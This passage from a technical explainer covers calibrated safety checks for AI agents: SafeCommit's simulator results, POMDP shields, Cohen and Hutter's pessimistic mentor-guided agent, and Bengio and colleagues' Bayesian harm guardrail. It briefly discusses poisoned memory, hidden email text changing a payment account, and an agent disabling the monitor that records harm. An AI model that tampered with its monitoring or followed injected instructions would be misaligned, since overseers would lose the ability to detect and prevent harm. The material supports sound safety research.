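One solution is to keep the weights fixed, as above. Dropping a reading can then only lower the blocking weight, so no probe has a negative score. The other, which Akewar and Ranjan describe in an appendix, is to compare actions. The agent finds the proposed action with the smallest unsafe weight and estimates how much the probe will reduce that minimum. Each result may change which action has the minimum.

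Suppose the agent also has a second address for the note, which is correct exactly when the first is out of date. Using the first address has an unsafe weight of 0.03 and using the second has 0.97, so the minimum is 0.03. Whatever the lookup finds, one address will be safe afterwards, so the minimum falls to zero and the lookup scores 0.03 even with renormalized probabilities. With only one proposed action, renormalizing the probabilities would again give every probe a score of zero. If the reversible move is available, the minimum is zero from the start, and the agent can move the files without a probe.

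Fixed weights can give a useless check a positive score, a defect that merging largely removes. Suppose an irrelevant fact, such as whether the folder was created on an even or an odd date, divides every reading into two equal halves. Checking the date removes half of R2's weight in either case, so it scores 0.035 for deletion, more than the recipient lookup scores for sending. If merging keeps the halves of R2 in one group, the check does not eliminate the group and scores zero.

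The underlying problem is older than language-model agents. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) considers a decision-maker who runs tests until a single decision would succeed under every remaining hypothesis. In SafeCommit's terms, testing stops once at least one action passes. Like SafeCommit, the paper groups hypotheses by the decisions that would succeed under them. In one example, a robot hand needs to locate a button only well enough to press it.

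Their score counts the combinations of hypotheses that no single decision fits, and weights each combination by the product of its hypotheses' fixed prior weights. Suppose deletion is right if the folder is not shared, and doing nothing is right if the folder is shared. Then there is only one such combination, with a weight of 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651, and the folder check always removes it.

An agent that always picks the test with the highest score does not plan ahead, but Javdani and colleagues prove that its expected number of tests is at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis and k depends on how the decisions overlap. For the folder, with k = 2 and p = 0.03, the factor is about 8. This bound is useless when there are only two tests to choose from, but the factor grows slowly as p shrinks, reaching about 29 when k = 2 and p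 is one in a million.

Javdani and colleagues assume that each hypothesis fully determines the result of each test, and the probes in SafeCommit's simulator work the same way. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) relaxes this assumption. There, an action can depend on several remembered claims, and the available checks overlap and differ in cost and reliability. Some claims cannot be checked. The agent chooses each check based on earlier results and may decline to act.

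### What the simulator shows

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit only in a simulator, without a language model or real tools. The simulator generates episodes with three to six readings, one of which is true, and draws each reading's score at random instead of computing it from evidence. The safety maps are exact because the designers wrote them by hand. A probe checks whether one particular reading is true and always returns the right answer.

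The episodes cover four kinds of memory fault: stale records, conflicting evidence, poisoned memory (planted false records) and changes in authorization. Akewar and Ranjan ran the program with 10 random seeds. Each run had 2,000 calibration episodes and 4,000 test episodes, or 40,000 test episodes in total across the seeds. The next table shows the results at α = 0.05, as percentages of all episodes.

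| Agent | Unsafe action | Task success | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the best reading | 41.2 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Runs one random probe, then acts | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Certifies, but never probes | 2.5 | 44.7 | 52.8 |
| Full SafeCommit | 2.6 | 97.4 | 0.0 |

Misleading evidence often looks better than the truth in these episodes by design, so the first figure does not estimate how often real agents go wrong. The random probe is a more informative comparison. A single random probe prevents most of the unsafe actions, and the full method cuts the rest by almost half. Random probes did worst on conflicting evidence, where they often examined a reading that had no bearing on the choice between actions.

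Across the four kinds of fault, the full method's rate of unsafe actions ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and task success was at least 96.1%. Poisoned memory and changes in authorization were the hardest. In these episodes, the simulator scores the true reading somewhat worse, and deceptive alternatives often rank highly. A single threshold for all four kinds will miss the true reading more often in those two, and the 5% limit applies only to the average.

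The following table shows the effect of limiting the number of probes per episode, again at α = 0.05 and in percent.

| Most probes allowed | Unsafe action | Task success | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 44.7 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 95.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 97.4 | 0.0 |

Two probes are always enough here, as expected with so few readings and perfect answers. The full method averages 0.55 probes per episode because an action passes immediately in 47.2% of episodes.

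Nearly all the unsafe actions come from those easy-looking episodes. Without probes, the agent acts in 47.2% of episodes and does harm in 2.5% of all episodes, so about 5.3% of its actions are unsafe. Probing lets it act in the remaining 52.8% and raises the share of episodes with harm by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the true reading is missing and the others all approve the same action, an agent that probes only when readings disagree over what is safe won't probe. Developers could estimate how often this happens by probing a random sample of the actions that pass immediately.

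The guarantee limits unsafe actions to 5% of all episodes, including those in which the agent does nothing, so the 5.3% does not break it. But an agent that falls back often can stay within the limit even if more than 5% of the actions it takes are unsafe.

The last experiment varied the risk level for the full method.

| Risk level α | Unsafe action (%) | Task success (%) | Acted (%) | Average probes |
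|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 0.50 |

The rate of unsafe actions is about half of α because an action that passes when the set omits the true reading can still be safe. The strictest setting also has the highest task success, though it uses slightly more probes. Probes in these tests are easy to run and never wrong, so a low α has almost no downside. The results therefore give little guidance on how to set α when a probe means interrupting a colleague.

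### Calibrating something other than readings

Other recent methods calibrate agents without listing readings. *CORA* (2026) is a safety layer for agents that operate a phone's interface. It gives each proposed action a single risk score and blocks actions that score above a calibrated threshold. For each blocked action, a second component names the type of risk and recommends reconsidering, stopping or asking the user. Using a risk score avoids the problem of missing readings, but the agent can't tell from the score alone which fact to check.

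Rahman and colleagues calibrate the arguments of a tool call separately. In their example, an agent pays an invoice that arrives by email. The email may legitimately supply the amount, but hidden text in it should not be able to change the account. A risk budget shared by all arguments has the same weakness as RAC's average guarantee. In their data, about 12% of arguments were targets such as accounts or recipients, so a 1% limit on violations across all arguments would permit violations in about 8% of targets.

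SafeCommit was tested with language models on two collections of simulated attacks. In one, a shared limit of 10% kept overall violations at 2.9% but let through every attacked target. Separate thresholds, with a 1% limit for targets, kept violations among targets between 0.0% and 0.3% for all six models. However, the method scored only 9.4% to 14.9% on the paper's measure of utility. Methods with one shared threshold scored up to 43.0% but exceeded the limit. The detector in this comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a deployed system would not have.

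SafeCommit's guarantee covers one decision at a time. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate entire runs, so the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. They combine the risk scores S₁, S₂, … of the steps into one score for the run:

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…

Ten steps that each score 0.05 give the run a score of about 0.40, so the method can reject a run over many small doubts even if no single step looks alarming. Rejecting a completed run does not restore a folder that the agent deleted at the third step, so the method also has an alarm that can interrupt the agent partway through.

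## Staying safe over many steps when the state is hidden

An agent that takes only certified actions can still end up with no safe action left. Suppose a scheduled cleanup job will soon wipe one of two folders, X or Y, and each holds results that somebody needs. The agent has time for three steps before the job runs. It can protect only one folder, and it doesn't know which one the job will wipe. It could find out from the folders' labels, but its task list also includes stripping old labels from folders.

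Stripping the labels harms nobody at the time. It also counts as safe on a safety map that covers later steps but evaluates each reading separately. If the job is going to wipe folder X, the agent can strip the labels and then protect X, and if the job is going to wipe folder Y, the agent can strip the labels and then protect Y. But without the labels, the agent can't find out which folder to protect, and whichever it chooses, somebody loses their results under one of the readings. If the agent reads the labels first, it has time to protect the right folder and still strip the labels.

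### The belief support

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of:

- a finite set of states, with a probability for each of being the starting state
- a finite set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′
- observation probabilities O(z | s′, a), the chance that the agent then observes z
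- a reward for each action in each state.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means the agent sees z but not the state. In the example, a state records which folder the job will wipe, whether the labels are still there, which folder the agent has protected, and how many steps remain.

The agent's belief is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. Its belief support, B, is the set of states with non-zero probability. This is a plausible set with the strictest possible standard, since no state drops out merely for being unlikely. After action a and observation z, the new support is

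B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′, a) > 0 }

The agent takes every state that the action could have led to and keeps those in which it could have seen what it saw.

At the start, the support is {X, Y}, where each letter stands for the state in which the job will wipe that folder. Reading the labels changes neither folder, so both states are still possible successors. But the observation "the job will wipe X" has probability zero in state Y, so after seeing it the agent has B′ = {X}. If the agent strips the labels instead, it sees the same confirmation in both states, so its support becomes {X without labels, Y without labels}. If it tries to read the labels later, it gets a blank in either state, so the support never shrinks.

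### Winning regions and shields

A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on past actions and observations. A belief support is winning if some policy, starting from it, has zero probability of ever reaching a harmful state. A winning region is a set of winning supports. In the folder example, one can work backwards from when the job runs. The following table assumes the agent hasn't protected a folder yet.

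| Steps left | Labels intact, target unknown | Labels gone, target unknown | Target known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | winning | losing | winning |
| 2 | winning | losing | winning |
| 1 | losing | losing | winning |

With one step left, the agent can either read the labels or protect a folder. It needs two steps to do both, and the labels must still exist.

A shield is a filter that blocks any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed:

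a is allowed in B ⇔ every B′ that can follow from B and a is winning

There is one B′ for each observation the agent might receive. At the start, the shield allows the agent to read the labels or wait. It blocks stripping the labels and protecting either folder on a guess. If the agent waits, reading the labels becomes the only allowed action. Once the agent knows the target, it may strip the labels, as long as it remembers what they showed. The agent can choose among the allowed actions by reward, as under the safety constraint for a single decision.

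*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) proves two facts about supports that explain the example. Any non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because removing starting states cannot add outcomes. So ruling out a false reading never turns a winning position into a losing one. The union of two winning supports is winning if a single policy wins from both, but otherwise it may be losing. With the labels gone, {X} and {Y} are each winning but need different policies, and {X, Y} is losing.

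Conformant planning is an earlier form of this idea, developed in research on automated planning. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state without any observations. If the agent could protect both folders, "protect X, then protect Y" would be such a plan. If it can protect only one, no conformant plan exists, because a fixed sequence protects the same folder whichever one the job will wipe. The agent then needs a plan that branches on what the labels show.

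A shield that only prevents harm would let an agent wait forever if waiting did no harm. Junges and colleagues therefore also require the policy to reach a goal with probability one, so their shield blocks dead ends. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, though the theory does not guarantee a limit on how long this takes.

### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

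The definition of a winning support uses probability only to require that the probability of harm is zero. The probability of a path from a starting state to harm is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each transition and observation, and the policy's choice of each action. This product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so a policy has zero probability of harm exactly when every path to harm contains an impossible step.

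Two beliefs with the same support make the same paths possible, so a policy that is safe starting from one is safe starting from the other. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the job will wipe X. If it strips the labels and protects X, the probability of harm is 0.001. That isn't zero, so the shield blocks the agent from stripping the labels, just as it would if the agent were 50% sure.

The support is not enough for weaker demands, such as having some chance of staying safe forever. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the system may settle permanently in a safe state or may be in a state from which disaster can follow, and the two look alike. Disaster is possible at every step, so a calculation that follows only the support wrongly treats it as inevitable, even though a system that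 has settled in the safe state stays safe.

### What the designer must know

The designer doesn't need the transition probabilities or the rewards, but does need to know what can happen. If the only aim is to avoid harm, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, require the model to include every transition that can really occur:

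P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇒ P_model(s′ | s, a) > 0

The formal definition gives the direction that safety needs, although a sentence just before their theorem states it the wrong way round. Transitions that exist only in the model enlarge the supports, which makes the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because its only route to the goal might otherwise depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

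If a model is missing a transition, a shield built on it can allow a dangerous action. At PocketOS, for example, a model that left out the loss of the backups would have represented the deletion as recoverable, so the shield could have allowed the deletion.

The model also has to be right about observations. Suppose a label can be out of date, so that "the job will wipe X" sometimes appears when the job will wipe Y. If the model leaves this out, the agent drops Y from its support and may protect the wrong folder. If the model includes it, reading the labels rules out nothing, so the agent has no winning policy even at the start, however unlikely a wrong label is.

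### Computing the winning region

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds whether the agent must only avoid harm or must also reach a goal. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the policy may also need an exponential amount of memory. If the agent could see the state, the computation would take only polynomial time and the policy would need no memory.

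No algorithm can compute, or even approximate, the highest achievable probability of staying safe over an unlimited number of steps for every POMDP. Zero probability of harm is a stricter requirement, but an algorithm can determine whether it is achievable.

Junges and colleagues compared two ways of computing a winning region. The exact method represents every support as a state of a larger model and checks this model with a standard verification program. The faster method uses a solver for logical constraints to search for simple policies, most of which react only to the current observation. The constraints describe which states a policy can reach and exclude the harmful ones. When the solver finds a policy, the method adds the supports from which it wins to the region. Later searches can treat reaching one of these supports as success, so the region grows backwards from the goal. The faster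 method never adds a losing support, but it may miss some winning ones, which limits the agent's choice of actions without making it less safe.

With a limit of 15 minutes on a laptop, the exact method finished 3 of 12 test models and the faster method finished all 12. The faster method took 2 seconds on a model with 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports, and 753 seconds on one with 816 states and nearly 10²⁶ supports.

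### Shields for learning agents

Carr and colleagues used such shields in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Without a shield, the agent has to do something harmful before it can learn not to. They used six simulated environments laid out on grids:

- Obstacle: cross a maze with traps, without knowing the exact starting point or how far each move will go
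- Refuel: drive a rover past an obstacle without running out of energy, with noisy readings of position and battery level
- Evade: reach an exit before a faster robot catches the agent
- Avoid: reach a goal while keeping away from patrolling robots
- Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves the grid
- Rocks: collect a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone

The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. The next table gives the number of safety violations over 5,000 episodes for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged across the six environments. An episode can contain at most one violation.

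| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The agent without a shield broke the safety rule in about 63% of episodes while learning, and still broke it often afterwards. With a shield there were no violations, as the theorem guarantees when the shield comes from an accurate model, which these simulations provided. The result confirms that the software works, but it doesn't measure how often a designer would overlook a transition when modelling a more complicated setting.

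Carr and colleagues gave agents their belief support and let them choose their own actions. These agents learned faster in some environments but still made unsafe choices, although the researchers do not report a separate count of their violations. In one run of Obstacle, the agent knew every cell it could be in. Moving south brought a large advantage from some of these cells and risked a collision from others. The agent moved south twice and hit a trap. The support describes only where the agent may be now, so the agent still has to work out which moves keep a safe continuation open.

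Giving an unshielded agent the shield's list of allowed actions didn't make it perform as well as a shielded one either. In Obstacle, an agent with this list, the belief support and its ordinary observations still did worse than a shielded agent with only the ordinary observations. Enforcement evidently matters during learning, because an agent that is free to ignore the list will sometimes do so.

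Shielded agents also tended to learn faster, since their episodes didn't end early in a crash. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. But a shield doesn't lead the agent to the goal, and in Evade a random agent reached it only 8% of the time with a shield, compared with about 1% without one.

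### Shields in parts

Computing a single shield soon becomes too slow as the model grows. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a local shield for each. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can block a harmful move into a neighboring part. When the agent runs, each local shield receives the portion of the belief support that lies in its part. The agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it.

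The table below shows some of the computing times in seconds, with a limit of 100,000.

| Environment and grid width | States in the full model | Single shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | over the limit | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | over the limit | 1,609 |
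| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | over the limit | 4,601 |

The paper claims to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods, but the sizes it lists show only about a fivefold gain, from 10,368 states with a single shield to 49,235 with local shields. For one still larger model, even counting the states exceeded the limit. Agents with local shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both reached 95% after learning.

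Splitting the model can bring back the problem with the folder labels. Suppose one part contains the states where the job will wipe X and another the states where it will wipe Y. Each local shield then receives a support with a single target, so each lets the agent strip the labels. At the last step, one shield allows only protecting X and the other only protecting Y, so no action passes both. The paper's theorem guarantees that no allowed sequence of actions reaches harm, which is still true here, but it doesn't guarantee that an allowed action always exists. A designer should therefore avoid separating states that the agent may be unable to tell apart.

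Splitting the problem can also cause a method to miss safe plans. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, describe a robot in a building with four rooms whose only safe route to its goal leads back through the previous room. A method that analyzes the rooms one by one misses this route, so it treats the robot's position as losing. Their method still handled a model with about 1.2 million states, for which computing a single shield exceeded the one-hour limit.

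They combined shields with a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. Without a shield, the planner entered unsafe states in every environment, averaging 192 times per run in the worst one. With shields, it never did so in ten runs of each environment. However, the planner keeps only a sample of possible states rather than the full belief support, and that sample may omit an unsafe state. With 10,000 independent samples, a state with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missing about 90% of the time. A larger sample reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

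### When nearly every observation is possible

The out-of-date label has a close parallel in robots that recognize their surroundings with a neural network. A network may occasionally mistake almost any state for any other, so an observation rules out very little and the shield may block nearly everything. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, accept that the support-based shield is safe but argue that it may be too conservative to use. They estimate from labeled data how often each state produces each observation, and they put a confidence interval around each estimate. Many beliefs are then compatible with the same history. Their shield allows an action if

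max over b of Σ b(s) over all s with a ∉ Ω(s) ≤ δ

where b ranges over the compatible beliefs, Ω(s) is the set of actions that a shield would allow if the agent could see state s, and δ is a small limit on risk. This is a chance constraint that must hold under the worst compatible belief. A label that is wrong once in a thousand cases would no longer make the folder problem unsolvable, though small permitted risks can add up over many steps. In four test environments, the method and its variants improved safety over the baselines, but the version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

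*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) likewise offers only a high probability of safety over a limited number of steps, and it doesn't need a precise model of the perception process. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the exchangeability behind conformal guarantees can fail when an agent follows a different policy from the one that collected the data, because it may visit different states. Their estimates avoid this particular problem because they describe each state separately, so it doesn't matter how often the agent visits each one.

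Relaxing the standard in this way causes another problem in the folder example. Scarbro and Mangal start from Ω, which describes an agent that can see the state. Such an agent has no use for labels, so Ω allows stripping them in both states. The sum in their rule is then zero under every belief, so the rule allows the action. Once the labels are gone, protecting either folder exceeds the limit if both targets are still reasonably likely. A shield computed on belief supports does block the stripping at the start, because it accounts for what the agent can learn later.

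## When the readings are theories of how the world works

A shield needs a model that includes every transition that can occur. An agent in a new environment rarely has one. It may instead have several theories that give the same description of the present state but predict different effects of an action. For example, the theories may differ on whether backups on Railway's platform survive when someone deletes a volume.

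The certification rule can treat each theory as a reading. A theory gives the probability of every possible next observation, based on the history so far and the agent's next action. This creates two new difficulties. The list of candidate theories may be infinite, and the evidence depends on the agent's actions. For example, an agent that never deletes a volume may never find out what deletion does.

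### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent for this situation. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models (their term for theories) and gives each a prior weight above zero. At every step it takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its plausible set W contains the most probable world-models, added in order of weight until their combined weight exceeds a share ρ (β in the paper). If the three readings of the folder were world-models, W would contain only R1 at ρ = 0.85, R1 and R2 at 0.95, and all three at 0.98.

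The agent then follows the policy whose worst expected reward over the plausible set is highest:

π* = argmax over π of [ min over ν in W of V(π, ν) ]

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from policy π over the whole future if world-model ν is true.

This is maximin, which in the folder example led to doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by giving the agent a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

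With probability one, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any small margin, and the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Roughly, each world-model either comes to predict correctly the observations that the agent's behavior produces, or loses its weight. If the mentor's policy kept looking clearly more rewarding, the agent would keep deferring and collecting evidence about that policy. The plausible world-models would then agree on how much reward the policy yields, and the agent would adopt it or something better.

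The proof assumes that the agent's world-models include the true environment and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's real policy. It also assumes that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, which ensures that the worst-case value is zero only finitely often. The environment may have infinitely many states, and some mistakes may be permanent. The theorem can't give a deadline in a setting this general. An agent may fall into a trap before it can learn that the trap exists, so no regret bound holds for every such environment.

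### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as the deletion of somebody else's results. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can change the ratio of their weights. If the plausible set contains μ_E, any policy that now causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will prefer any policy with a positive worst-case value, and will defer to the mentor if there is none.

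The twin also has to stay in the plausible set. The true environment's posterior rarely falls far below its prior, for a reason that also underlies a later bound by Bengio and colleagues, and the twin's weight is a fixed fraction of it. The result is

P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − ρ) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior. If that prior is 1 in 10,000 and the permitted probability is 5%, ρ must be at least 0.999995.

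Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that evidence raises the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over. This helps only up to a point, because the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true environment's weight. If that fraction is a hundredth, the twin's weight can never exceed about 1% of the total, and ρ must still be about 0.9995.

The set of world-models must contain the twin, which it does if a program can detect E within the computing limits that define the set. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance, which makes the theorem attractive to a designer worried about unforeseen disasters. But the proof applies equally to disasters and harmless novelties, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids being the first to cause either. The protection also ends once E has happened. If the mentor deletes a shared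 folder once, the twin for that event predicts zero reward from then on, so the next positive reward rules it out.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent can learn to do better than its mentor rather than just imitate it, at least where the mentor has already shown that the actions are harmless. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time.

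The agent is a mathematical ideal, because updating weights over a large set of world-models takes far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter hope approximations will keep some of its properties.

### The most cautious member of a committee

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower task, in which another system proposes an action and a guardrail checks whether the probability of harm is low enough to allow the action. That probability depends on the true theory, which nobody knows.

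They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the result may be too low, because the correct member may be outnumbered. The highest estimate can't be too low, because the correct member's estimate is no higher. Real theories don't all fit the data equally well, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each one is, or a single absurd theory could block every action.

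When the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the guardrail can combine plausibility and harm in a product. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm from the action according to theory τ. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the largest value of

P(τ | data) · h(τ)

and uses h(τ′) as its estimate. Suppose that deletion has a 1% chance of harm in R1 and is certain to do harm in R2. The products are 0.009 and 0.07, so the guardrail uses R2 and puts the probability of harm at 100%. If new evidence lowers R2's weight to 0.5%, R1 has the larger product, about 0.0096, and the estimate drops to 1%.

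With enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The true theory τ* eventually has the largest posterior of all, so replacing the weight of τ′ with the weight of τ* can only increase the product:

P(τ* | data) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | data) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | data) · h(τ*)

Dividing by P(τ* | data) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*). The proof requires a countable set of distinct theories in which the true one has a prior above zero. It shows that some amount of data is sufficient, but the guardrail cannot detect when it has that much. In the last example, R2 could still be true, and the 1% estimate would then be badly wrong.

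### When the data depend on the agent

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because what it sees next depends on what it has just done. The true theory may then never dominate, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to lose much of its weight.

Let W_t be one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory after t observations. If the true theory generates the data, W_t does not increase on average. Suppose the true theory and one rival each start with a probability of 0.5, so W_0 is 2. The true theory gives result A a probability of 0.8, and the rival gives it 0.5.

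- After A, the true theory's weight is 0.4 / 0.65, or about 0.615, and W_1 is 1.625.
- After B, its weight is 0.1 / 0.35, or about 0.286, and W_1 is 3.5.

Result A occurs 80% of the time, so the average of W_1 is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as the starting value. With any number of theories, the average never exceeds the old value. Updating divides by the probability that the true theory gave to the result, and averaging multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel and what remains adds up to at most the old value. Mathematicians call a process that never rises on average a supermartingale.

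A gambler can't expect to profit from holding a stock whose price behaves this way. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, the gambler could buy at the start, sell at that point, and make money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a bound. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(true theory | data) ≥ δ · P(true theory) at every step

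In the example with two theories, the true one has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

The true theory can lose weight permanently. Suppose the agent's first observation has only a 5% probability under the true theory but is certain under a rival, and the two theories make identical predictions afterwards. The true theory then loses most of its weight relative to the rival, and no later evidence restores it. Bengio and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the bound is essentially as tight as possible.

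### The plausibility cutoff

Because the true theory tends to keep a certain minimum weight, a guardrail can ignore theories far below that minimum. The plausibility cutoff θ (α in the paper) determines which ones it ignores. List the theories from most to least probable, and write p₁, p₂, … for their posterior weights. The plausible set keeps the n-th theory if

pₙ ≥ θ · (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

For the folder, R1 always stays. R2 has a weight of 0.07 out of a running total of 0.97, a share of about 0.072. R3 has a weight of 0.03 out of a running total of 1, a share of 0.03.

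| Cutoff θ | Plausible set | Delete the files | Send the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | passes | passes |
| 0.05 | R1, R2 | blocked | passes |
| 0.02 | R1, R2, R3 | blocked | blocked |

The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm under any theory in the set is above a limit C. In this example, harm is either certain or impossible under each reading, so the guardrail gives the same results as the certification rule. At θ = 1, it relies on the best reading.

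It would be easy to take a cutoff of 0.05 for a 5% risk of missing the truth, but the theorem requires

θ < δ · P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior from before any of the evidence. When this holds, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, and the highest harm estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true one. Suppose R3 is true and its prior was 0.03. For a δ of 5%, the cutoff must be below 0.0015. With a cutoff of 0.05 the theorem guarantees nothing, because δ would have to be larger than one. Since designers don't know which theory is true, they have to set the cutoff for the least probable theory they want to be protected against.

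Unlike SafeCommit's calibration, the bound for dependent data needs no past cases with known answers and covers every step of an agent's run at once. But it depends on a well-chosen prior.

A low cutoff also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose that in one theory "harm" means that harm occurs, and in another it means that the monitoring system records harm. The two theories agree while the monitoring works, so the data can't distinguish them, just as they can't distinguish Cohen and Hutter's twins. If the cutoff is low enough to keep both theories, and disabling the monitor is harmful under the first, the guardrail blocks the first attempt to disable the monitor.

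### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward from it. There were 10 arms, each with a known list of 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden vector determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and random noise was added to each reward. There were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate vectors, and the agent began with equal weights on all of them. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps.

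| Guardrail | Whose harm estimate it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's | Almost no explosions when C was low, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | The weighted average of all theories | No explosions when C was low; frequent ones at higher C, generally with less reward than cheating |
| Independent-data | The theory with the largest product of weight and harm | Very cautious, much like a low cutoff |
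| Cutoff, θ near 1 | The most cautious of very few theories | Few rejections and frequent explosions |
| Cutoff, θ in the middle | The most cautious of the leading theories | Close to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Cutoff, θ near 0 | The most cautious of a large set of theories | Almost every action rejected, with few explosions and little reward |

The cheating guardrail has access to the true theory but still fails at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each step, and a 10% risk at every step compounds to about 93% over 25 steps.

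For δ = 0.05 and a uniform prior over 1,024 vectors, the theorem requires a cutoff below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. At the first step, this cutoff keeps all 1,024 vectors, including the one in which every feature adds reward, so any arm with many features looks dangerous. A cutoff of 0.05 would keep only 20 of the equally probable vectors, and which 20 would depend on how the program breaks ties. The guarantee therefore holds only for cutoffs in the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything, and not for those that left the agent useful.

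A separate test measured how often the cutoff guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. This happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but that doesn't show that a higher cutoff is safe in practice. With a high cutoff, most of the successes came from actions with little risk, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5.

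The bandit problem is small enough for a computer to go through every theory, which nobody can do for a coding agent. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and search for cautious theories. They point out that a learned estimator makes errors, and that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. They also want bounds that work with partial explanations, since a complete theory of the agent's surroundings would be far too large to handle.

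### Hypotheses about part of the world

The guarantees so far require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with the example of an agent that watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, say 90% heads and 10% heads. The agent becomes nearly certain of each false theory infinitely often, as its weights swing between the two.

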